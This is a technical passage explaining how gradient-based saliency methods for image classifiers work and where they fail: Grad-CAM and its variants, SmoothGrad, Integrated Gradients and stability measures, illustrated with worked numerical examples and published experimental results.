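Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can show that an explanation method is faithful. Another option is to build a network whose blind spots are known in advance, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) did in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They started from VGG-16, removed its last pooling step and reduced its final feature maps to 256 grids of 14 by 14. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed at zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows of these grids, so nothing in those rows can affect the class score.

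A cell in the final grid responds to a wide area of the image, so pixels some way below the fifth row of cells still influence the score. Tracing the connections back to the image, the researchers found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, a "dead zone" covering 24 percent of the image, have no influence. The network was still a reasonable classifier after training on ImageNet. Its top prediction was right 66.5 percent of the time, against 71.5 percent for the same design without the mask.

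The test images had an animal in each part. One set of 100 images joined the upper part of an ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another from the same class. For a second set of 100, an image generator drew one animal stacked on another of the same kind, and the researchers cropped the results so that one of the two was mostly in the dead zone. They then computed the share of each heatmap's magnitude (the square root of its summed squared values) that fell in the dead zone. A correct heatmap scores 0 and a uniform one about 49. The averages were as follows:

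| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which choose channel weights without gradients, scored between 18.5 and 21.0. The problem is therefore using one weight for a whole feature map, however that weight is chosen. The filters respond to the lower animal as they would to any animal, and a channel that matters for the upper animal has a high weight everywhere.

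Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a small, untrained network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image patch is not blank, including in the ignored half. The proof is less informative about trained networks than the experiment is, because it relies on random weights being as likely to be negative as positive. Before the ReLU, the heatmap's expected value in the ignored half is therefore zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive.

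The experiment proves that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that the model cannot use, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately put an animal in the region the model ignored, and few networks ignore a whole band of their feature maps. Most give different positions different weights, which leads to milder errors of the same kind.

### What enlarging the grid hides

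HiResCAM scores perfectly on this test but makes the opposite error. The gradients are zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid, so the enlarged HiResCAM map is blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image, although only 24 percent of the image cannot affect the class score. Pixels in the remaining 37 percent can change the score, but the heatmap gives them no importance.

The mismatch comes from enlarging the grid. The top five rows of the grid lie over the top 80 pixel rows, and the enlarged map places their heat roughly there, but those cells respond to pixels as far down as row 170. Enlarging treats each cell as if it depended only on the block of pixels beneath it, when several rounds of convolution and pooling have mixed in information from far outside that block. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore holds for cells of the last feature maps, not for pixels. Every method that enlarges a grid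 from a late layer has this limitation, and with a 7-by-7 grid the blocks are 32 pixels wide instead of 16.

### Dropping negative values, and LayerCAM

After the final ReLU, a zero in the heatmap can mean that a position had no effect or that it lowered the score, as the bottom right did in the earlier example with two channels. Some methods drop negative values earlier, which has larger effects. LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, multiplies cell by cell as HiResCAM does but first sets negative gradients to zero:

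H(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)) × A_k(i, j) )

It is designed to produce usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and to combine them with the coarse map from the last layer. In the worked example it gives the correct answer, 0 and 8. It also assigns nothing to the bottom rows of the masked VGG-16, where the gradients are all zero. For users who want sharper outlines, it addresses the coarse grid as well as the averaging. However, Eshghi and colleagues warn that high resolution can amplify noise when a map is only weakly tied to the class.

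LayerCAM can highlight a position that counts against the class if the channels' gradients there have different signs. Suppose that at one position the first channel has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 1, and the second has an activation of 5 and a gradient of −1. The position's total contribution is 3 − 5 = −2, so HiResCAM leaves it dark. LayerCAM discards the second channel's negative gradient before adding, so it gives the position a value of 3.

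Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ ignore evidence against a class and so tend to highlight whatever is in the foreground. This makes them good at finding objects but unreliable as explanations. Cai's example is a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, with a heatmap for "yellow lady's slipper," an orchid that the network ranks as the least likely class. Cai says a good method should not highlight the animals in this case.

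### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed Grad-CAM++ to fix a different problem, that Grad-CAM gives small objects too little weight. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to a different part of an object, or to a different copy of it. The first has 15 active cells, the second 4 and the third 2, all with an activation and a gradient of 1. Grad-CAM's channel weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly vanishes from the heatmap, although the score is as sensitive to each of its cells as to those of the larger parts. Dividing by the number of active cells instead of all 80 would make the three weights equal.

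To achieve something similar in real networks, Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

α_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_k(i, j) × ReLU( ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j) )

a_k(i, j) = 1 / ( 2 + T_k × ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j) )

Here T_k is the sum of all activations in channel k. The second formula is a simplification that holds when the score passes through an exponential function and the layers above use only ReLUs. In the illustration it gives weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together than Grad-CAM's.

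Using VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation photographs, the researchers multiplied each picture by its heatmap, which darkens the regions marked as unimportant. The predicted class's probability fell by an average of 36.8 percent with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6 percent with Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2012, overlap with annotated boxes was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM at one of the thresholds tested. Thirteen people compared the two methods' maps for 250 photographs, and Grad-CAM++ received 110 points to Grad-CAM's 56, with the rest going to "same." Participants chose the map that best described the object, which tests localization, though the study presents the result as evidence of trust.

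The drop in probability is a doubtful measure too, because a broader heatmap darkens less of the picture. Cai cites a deliberately useless method, "Fake-CAM," that marks every pixel but one as important and gets a nearly perfect score.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the formula seldom produces the result shown in the illustration. In a real VGG-16, the product T_k × ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j) is usually small compared with 2, so the factor a_k stays close to 1/2. For one sample image, most values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. Rescaling the heatmap removes a constant factor and leaves Grad-CAM without its negative gradients. In the illustration, a constant factor would restore Grad-CAM's proportions of 15 to 4 to 2.

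To test this, they took 4,219 photographs that VGG-16 had classified correctly and with confidence, ran the darkened versions through the network, and compared the resulting probabilities. Maps from Grad-CAM++ gave probabilities 1.24 times as high as maps from Grad-CAM, by geometric mean. Dropping the negative gradients from Grad-CAM gave a factor of 1.16, and the result differed from Grad-CAM++ by a factor of only 1.06. That difference was only 1.01 when they used gradients of the probability instead of the class score. Most of the benefit of Grad-CAM++ therefore comes from ignoring negative gradients.

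Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation. It has one equation per class but an unknown for every activation, so there are infinitely many solutions. It also treats the unknowns as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the activations. The same mistake in solving αx = x² would be to differentiate both sides and conclude that α = 2x, when the correct answer is α = x. The formula is also unstable because its denominator can come close to zero. Across 10,000 photographs, the factor that is normally near 0.5 ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000.

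Grad-CAM++ still uses one weight for the whole feature map, so it has the same fault as in the worked example. It scored worse than Grad-CAM in the blind-area test.

### XGrad-CAM

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) took a more principled route in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*. They asked which channel weights would come closest to satisfying two conditions. Under "sensitivity," a channel's total heat should equal the fall in the class score when the channel's activations are set to zero. Under "conservation," the heat of all channels together should equal the score. Their solution, XGrad-CAM, weights each gradient by the share of the channel's activation at that position:

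α_k = Σ_i Σ_j [ A_k(i, j) / T_k ] × ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

Gradients at inactive positions no longer count, so a channel cannot gain weight from places where its pattern is absent. The conditions hold only approximately because part of the score comes from constants inside the later layers. Fu and colleagues measured this part on 1,000 images and found it small at the last layers of five networks but large at earlier layers.

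In the worked example, XGrad-CAM gives the channel a weight of (2/6) × 4 = 4/3, so the heatmap has 5.33 at the top left and 2.67 at the top right. These add up to 8, which is the class score, and removing the channel would also lower the score by 8, so both conditions hold. But XGrad-CAM corrects only the size of each channel's contribution, not its location, so two thirds of the heat is still in the top-left cell, which has no effect on the score.

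It also fails badly when the target layer's activations can be negative, as they can directly after a convolution and before the ReLU. On ResNet-18 with that target layer, Cai found that keeping only the regions it highlighted reduced the predicted class's probability by 48.4 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for Grad-CAM and 72.3 percent for random channel weights. This is probably because positive and negative activations cancel in T_k, and dividing by a number near zero produces erratic weights.

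### ShapleyCAM

Cai's own method starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. Each member receives the average amount they add, taken over every order in which the members could join. Cai treats the grid positions as the members and the model's output as the earnings. An exact calculation would require an output for every subset of positions, and 196 positions have too many subsets to compute, so Cai approximates the output near the given image.

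With a linear approximation, a position's Shapley value is the sum of its gradients times its activations. That is the HiResCAM map, which therefore has a justification beyond the guarantee for one type of network. ShapleyCAM adds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradients themselves change:

W = g − ½ H X

Here X is the list of all activations in the target layer, g is the list of gradients, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For example, suppose the layer has one activation, x = 3, and the output is x², which is 9. The gradient is 6, so gradient times activation is 18, twice the output. The second derivative is 2, so the correction gives W = 6 − ½ × 2 × 3 = 3, and W times the activation is 9, which matches the output.

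ShapleyCAM then averages W over positions and uses the averages as channel weights, as Grad-CAM does with gradients. A variant, ShapleyCAM-H, skips the averaging. Applied to the score in the worked example, which is linear and has no second derivatives, ShapleyCAM reproduces Grad-CAM's wrong answer and ShapleyCAM-H reproduces HiResCAM's correct one:

| Method | Multiplier for the feature map | Top left | Top right |
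|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.33 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| ShapleyCAM | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| HiResCAM, LayerCAM, ShapleyCAM-H | 0 at top left, 4 at top right | 0 | 8 |

The second derivatives improve the measured results very little. On ResNet-50, a combined measure of retained probability, consistency and simplicity rose from 78.64 for Grad-CAM to 78.77 for ShapleyCAM. Small gains are expected for ReLU networks because their class scores are piecewise linear, with no curvature within each piece. Cai gets curvature by using the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability as the output.

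A class-score map for "tiger cat" can also cover the boxer, because some of the dog's features raise both scores. A map based on the probability subtracts the evidence for competing classes, but it fades to nothing when the network is almost certain. This happened with a photograph of an axolotl to which ResNet-18 gave a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. With Cai's sum, the map stays focused on the chosen class and doesn't vanish.

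### The case for plain Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM averages the gradients because the gradient at a single position can be noisy. The feature maps preserve the image's layout fairly dependably, so Cai describes Grad-CAM as giving up some accuracy about contributions to keep more of the feature maps' content. If the errors at the 196 positions of a 14-by-14 grid were independent, averaging would reduce the typical error by a factor of 14. This helps when the true gradients are similar across the grid, but when they differ, as in the worked example, even a precise average misstates the gradients at individual positions.

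Cai's tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs seem at first to favor averaging. The table gives Grad-CAM's result first and HiResCAM's second, in percent:

| Network | Probability lost when only highlighted regions remain (lower is better) | Probability lost when highlighted regions are removed (higher is better) | Overall brightness of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 22.7 / 25.1 | 38.7 / 35.7 | 30.1 / 27.9 |
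| ResNet-18 | 20.0 / 21.5 | 51.1 / 49.4 | 38.4 / 37.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.9 / 18.0 | 38.4 / 37.4 | 36.4 / 35.2 |

Grad-CAM wins both tests on all three networks, but its maps are also brighter overall. This gives it an advantage, because a brighter map keeps more of the picture in the first test and removes more of it in the second. On the combined measure, which penalizes large maps, HiResCAM leads by about 0.2 points on all three networks. It's unclear from these results whether averaging helps more by removing noise than it hurts by confusing positions.

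*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes a compromise called SSG-CAM, which smooths the gradients with a Gaussian kernel. The kernel blends nearby values, so it can reduce noise without replacing the whole grid of gradients with one number. The paper also notes that Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, can lose fine detail that distinguishes one class from another.

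On networks with global average pooling, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM, because each channel's gradient is the same at every position. Before the ReLU, this heatmap divides the class score exactly among the positions, apart from a constant. ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet all have this design, so the failure in the worked example cannot occur on them if the user picks the right target layer. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM do worse than plain Grad-CAM on these networks because they discard the channels that count against the class, so their heatmaps no longer divide the score exactly.

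The right target layer is the one whose output goes directly into the pooling. In a ResNet, this is the output of the final block, after its last ReLU. The last convolution comes slightly earlier, and the operations between the two block the gradient at some positions but not others. The two ResNet rows in the table come from that earlier layer, which is why Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ in those rows. Taking "the last convolutional layer" literally therefore loses the exact decomposition that the network's design allows.

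## Why gradient maps are noisy and shift with small changes to the image

Averaging the gradients makes Grad-CAM somewhat less accurate, and the usual justification is that individual gradients are noisy. The noise is easiest to see in the older maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which plot the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Bright pixels in these maps tend to cluster around the object, but many are scattered across the background. Two photographs that look identical can produce maps with their brightest pixels in different places, even when the classifier gives the same answer for both.

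Gradient maps are noisy and unstable because gradients can change abruptly between similar images, downsampling layers leave a regular pattern in the gradients, and they shrink toward zero where the class score has leveled off. The first two problems affect Grad-CAM less than they do pixel-level maps.

### Gradients that jump between similar images

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations for the scattered pixels. The network might really depend on them, in which case the map is right, or the class score might have small ripples that change its slope without much effect on its value. To look for ripples, they added faint random noise to an image and followed the derivatives of a single pixel along the line between the original and the noisy copy. The two images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image on the line correctly,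 but the pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue changed a great deal.

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel with value x, and its score is 2x plus a zigzag that rises by 0.05 over a distance of 0.01, falls by 0.05 over the next 0.01, and so on. The score always stays within 0.05 of 2x, but its slope alternates between 2 + 5 = 7 and 2 − 5 = −3. Two nearly identical images can therefore have gradients of 7 and −3, and neither reflects the pixel's overall effect, which is 2.

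The scores of ReLU networks are roughly of this kind. As long as a change to the image doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, the score is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient stays constant. When a ReLU switches, the gradient can jump.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how this worsens with depth. They built untrained networks with one number as input, one as output and 200 ReLUs in every hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighboring inputs had similar gradients when the network had a single hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

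They treat the gradient as a sum over all paths through the network, where a path counts only if every ReLU along it is on. For a typical pair of inputs, each input turns on half of the ReLUs in a layer, and a quarter are on for both, so half of the ReLUs that are on for one input are also on for the other. After L layers, the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. With random weights, only the shared paths make the two gradients similar, so the correlation between them is also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 at ten layers.

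The correlation between gradients falls much more slowly with depth in ResNets because their skip connections add a block's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. When ResNets also use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales each block's contribution down to a tenth.

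These formulas don't apply directly to a working classifier, because the proofs cover fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. Two nearly identical photographs also share more active ReLUs than a typical pair, so the correlation between their gradients should fall more slowly. The role of L, the number of layers between the output and the point where the gradient is taken, probably carries over. A pixel gradient has to pass through every layer.

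### Checkerboards from downsampling

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps in two common ways. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of a group of neighboring values, and a strided convolution moves its filter two positions at a time instead of one. Both leave a fine pattern in the gradient.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example for strided convolution that is easy to check by hand. A 2-by-2 filter has the weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. Because it moves two positions at a time, it covers each pixel only once, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights. The derivative of the summed output with respect to a pixel is simply that weight. For a 4-by-4 image, the gradient is

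```
1   1   1   1
1  −1   1  −1
1   1   1   1
1  −1   1  −1
```

whatever the image contains. If the filter moved one position at a time, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights and have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

In max-pooling, the backward pass sends the whole derivative to the largest value in each group and nothing to the others, whereas average pooling would spread it evenly. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the fine patterns in a ResNet-50's gradients grew at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the cause is the architecture, not what the network has learned. They also removed the fine patterns from the gradient and checked how well it predicted the class score of a slightly altered image. The error hardly changed, which suggests that the fine patterns contain little information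 about how the score responds to small changes in the image.

Muzellec and colleagues therefore filter out the patterns with FORGrad, which tunes the amount of filtering to each network and type of map. On ResNet-50, it raised the faithfulness of the plain gradient map, measured as the insertion score minus the deletion score, from 0.18 to 0.28. They tuned the filter to maximize this measure, but on different photographs. The benefit was smaller for a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling.

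Herdt and colleagues instead addressed the cause by training a smoother substitute for each strided convolution except the first. The maps became less noisy, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 percent. They then tested maps made with DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference image backward through the network. On average over their ImageNet networks, insertion improved by about 2 percent but deletion got about 12 percent worse. Herdt and colleagues suspect that the original networks rely on some pixels more than on their neighbors because of the way the filters skip. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately reflects this uneven reliance, and a smoother map hides it.

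### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' own remedy is to average the ripples away. SmoothGrad works as follows:

1. Make n copies of the image and add fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Compute the gradient map of the chosen class for every copy.
3. Average the n maps.

As a formula, with ε_i for the noise in copy i and M_c for the gradient of class c's score:

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i)

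In the zigzag example, about half the copies have a gradient of 7 and half have −3, so the average is close to 2. Averaging the gradients over the noise gives the same result as averaging the scores and then taking the gradient, so SmoothGrad describes a slightly blurred version of the model. The blurring helps if the ripples are meaningless, but it can also hide meaningful ones.

The user has to choose σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10 to 20 percent of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because they had no correct maps to compare them with. The best noise level varied from image to image. Fifty copies require fifty backward passes. In Muzellec and colleagues' timings, SmoothGrad took 46.6 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.78 seconds for the plain gradient.

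The added noise can cause problems by creating pixel values that no real image contains. A black pixel already has the lowest possible value, so the noise makes it darker than black in half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range values as a separate source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps and reports that they make up as much as 12.62 percent.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

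SmoothGrad does not help when the class score has leveled off, or saturated. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This equals min(x, 1), so the output rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give x no importance, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to copies of the input hardly changes this, because only about one copy in 2,300 falls below 1, where the slope is not zero.

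If a few features are enough for a high "dog" score, the score can level off once the classifier detects the ears and muzzle. A small change to either then has little effect on the score, so the gradient there can be smaller than at an irrelevant background pixel.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black one. It collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

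IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x_i is the value of pixel i in the image, x′_i is its value in the baseline, F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the line runs from a baseline of 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the result is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly how much x raised the output.

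A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps m.
2. Make m images by blending the baseline and the original in equal steps, ending at the original.
3. Compute the gradient for each and average them.
4. Multiply the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the image and the baseline.

With five steps, the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps, the result is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 percent of the exact value. Users can check this because the values of an exact map add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness rules out the total failure in the example, since the only input that changed must be assigned the whole difference.

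Integrated Gradients does not remove the ripples and can collect more of them. In the example, the gradient on the plateau is exactly 0 and adds nothing, but a real network's score still ripples on its plateau. If the score levels off soon after leaving the baseline, most of the averaged gradients come from the plateau. Muzellec and colleagues measured how far maps for ResNet-50 moved when they added random noise to the image. Integrated Gradients scored 0.72, the plain gradient 0.67 and SmoothGrad 0.22, where lower is steadier.

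### What the baseline and the path decide

A black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, because the last step multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. If a classifier recognizes a black ball on a white background, the map will leave the ball dark however much the classifier relied on it. A white baseline would have the same problem with white objects. A baseline of random noise avoids favoring one color, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

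The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller of the two and gets all the credit. It also gets all the credit if x₂ rises to 3 first and x₁ rises afterward, but if x₁ rises first, all the credit goes to x₂. Averaging these last two paths gives each input 1/2, which is the Shapley value. The credits add up to 1 in every case, so all of these results satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring the straight-line result to the Shapley value, or the reverse, seems somewhat subjective.

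They favored the straight line because it is simple and treats interchangeable inputs alike, which they argued no other path method does. Later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, showed that other sets of conditions do identify it uniquely. A user who accepts one of those sets has a reason to choose the straight line, but the proofs don't determine which baseline to use.

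In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether heatmaps depend on the baseline of the pixel values. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, so they argue that the heatmaps should be the same too.

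A one-pixel network shows what happens. Let the score be 3x in the original version and 3(x + 1) in the shifted one, and let the pixel have the value 0.8, which becomes −0.2:

| | Original version | Shifted version |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 2.4 | 2.4 |

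The plain gradient passes the test, but multiplying it by the pixel value fails. Integrated Gradients fails with a baseline of 0 but passes with a black one, because the black baseline shifts from 0 to −1 along with the image. SmoothGrad gets the same result as the method it averages. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant, Integrated Gradients failed with the black baseline too, and the pattern appeared in the heatmap.

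These failures probably come from the choice of baseline, not from the method. In the shifted version, 0 means white instead of black, so the −0.6 in the table is correct, because this pixel lowers the score by 0.6 compared with a white pixel. The baseline also explains the result for the checkered pattern. If the pattern is added to both the baseline and the image, the difference between them and the gradients along the line stay the same, so the map does too. The test shows that a baseline has to be chosen for what its values represent to the network. If software always fills in zeros, the baseline can be white, gray or black depending on how someone prepared the images, and the user may not notice.

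Recent path methods try to reduce the dependence on these choices. Guided Integrated Gradients keeps the baseline but replaces the straight path with one that avoids some of the noise by changing only the pixels with the smallest derivatives at each step. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) drops the baseline. Its method, SIGMA, starts from the image and changes it step by step to lower the model's confidence in the predicted class, until the confidence is below 1 percent. At each step, SIGMA computes the pixel gradients and scales them so that they sum to the confidence lost in that step. The final map is the sum of these scaled gradients.

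This gives most weight to the steps where the model's confidence fell most, and little to those on a plateau. For a photograph of a ladybug, Henry and colleagues revealed pixels in order of importance and tracked how quickly the confidence returned. The area under the confidence curve was 0.92 when they ranked pixels using only gradients from the steep part of the path, 0.69 using only those from the plateau, and 0.42 for a random order. Plateau gradients are therefore less informative, but they still carry some information about which pixels matter.

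SIGMA still has settings, including a step size and the strength of the random changes that shape its path. Because the path is random, Henry and colleagues average over seven paths. A more serious worry is that the paths end at images people can still recognize but for which the model gives the right class almost no probability. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against baselines of this kind, because the map can then show the peculiarities of the specially altered image. Completeness is also less reassuring than in Integrated Gradients, because SIGMA gets it by rescaling, which could give almost any map the right sum.

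Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every method of this kind makes assumptions. They want studies to report the baseline and the path with the heatmap. Readers would then at least know that the map could not have highlighted the black ball.

### Max-Sensitivity

To compare the steadiness of different maps, one needs to fix how much the image may change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined Max-Sensitivity as the largest change in the heatmap within a given distance r of the image:

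MaxSens(x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here Φ(x) is the heatmap for image x, and the double bars denote the size of a difference, by default the square root of its summed squares. In practice, one samples many images y and keeps the largest change found, so the estimate can be lower than the true maximum. Halving every value in the map halves the score, so comparing methods requires maps on the same scale.

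The saturated function min(x, 1) shows what the measure rewards. With r = 0.1, there are two places worth comparing:

| Method | Max-Sensitivity at x = 1.05 | Max-Sensitivity at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Near the bend, the gradient can jump from 0 to 1, while Integrated Gradients changes only as much as the output does. At x = 2, the gradient is steady but useless because it gives no credit to the only input. More generally, Yeh and colleagues point out that a heatmap that is the same for every image gets the best possible score. The definition also allows the prediction to change between x and y, in which case a good map should change too.

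For this reason they pair it with infidelity, the average squared error in using the map to predict how the output responds to a larger change in the image. They proved that a smoothed map's Max-Sensitivity is at most the average Max-Sensitivity of the unsmoothed maps for nearby images. In their ImageNet test, SmoothGrad lowered the Max-Sensitivity of gradient maps multiplied by the image from 1.16 to 0.59, and infidelity fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but Max-Sensitivity stayed at 1.15. Smoothing can therefore make a map steadier without making it less faithful, though it did not make the CIFAR-10 maps steadier.

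A smoother map does not necessarily help people see what a network relies on. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network that relied on the animal and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at heatmaps and had to work out which half the network used. They were right 47 percent of the time with plain gradients, 50 percent with SmoothGrad and 53 percent with Integrated Gradients, about what guessing would give. They were right 88 percent of the time with a map computed to have the lowest infidelity when one half or the other changes, though that map had an advantage because the perturbations used to compute it matched the question.

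Max-Sensitivity measures the worst-case change in an explanation, but a user may care more about ordinary variation. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, average the change in the explanation over small, ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise. If the average change is Δ, their reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ), so 1 means no change. They report that Integrated Gradients can vary substantially under such disturbances, and they class it and Grad-CAM++ as only partly stable when the input changes slightly.

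### When the prediction stays the same

Changes to the heatmap are most troubling when the model's answer stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. For plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels, on average, were still in the top 1,000 afterward. If two sets of 1,000 pixels share 300, their intersection over union is 0.18.

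Changes of the same size had a much larger effect when they were designed to move the map. The predicted class never changed, and the model's confidence barely changed. In one image of a trailer truck, the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

The random-noise result is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know which part of the picture mattered. The top 1,000 pixels are about 2 percent of the image, and the same study found that random noise changed local patches of the maps but left their overall shape largely intact. A user can therefore put some trust in a broad bright area that appears under ordinary noise, but not in the exact pixels. Neither can be trusted if someone has deliberately tampered with the image.

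Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility by the curvature of the class score. When the image changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so H is zero and its gradient map is the same for every image.

The more pixels an image has, the more a small change to each one can shift the gradient. Suppose the score is a curved function of a single weighted sum of the pixels, with 150,528 equal weights whose squares add up to 1. Each weight is then about 1/388. Random changes of at most ε per pixel mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about ε. If every pixel changes by ε in the same direction, the sum moves by about 388ε. To a first approximation, the change in the gradient is proportional to the change in the sum. This is why designed changes affect the map so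 much more than random ones, and why maps were steadier for the small images of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet photographs.

In this simple model, the changes to the image that most affect the map also change the prediction, but in deeper networks they don't have to. All the images with the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but can turn the gradient toward quite different pixels.

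Dombrowski and colleagues made this argument in detail in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). The more sharply the surface curves, the more a map can change while the output stays nearly constant. A ReLU network is an extreme case, because its surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. Their remedy is to round off the creases by replacing each ReLU with a function called softplus when computing the map:

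softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz))

A large β gives almost the original ReLU, and lowering it makes the bend gentler. Applied to min(x, 1) with β = 10, softplus turns the jump in the gradient at x = 1 into a slope. At x = 1.05, this lowers the gradient's Max-Sensitivity from 1 to 0.24. The smoothed gradient is still almost zero at x = 2, so softplus does not fix saturation. As with SmoothGrad, the map becomes steadier because it describes a slightly different function, but softplus needs one backward pass instead of fifty.

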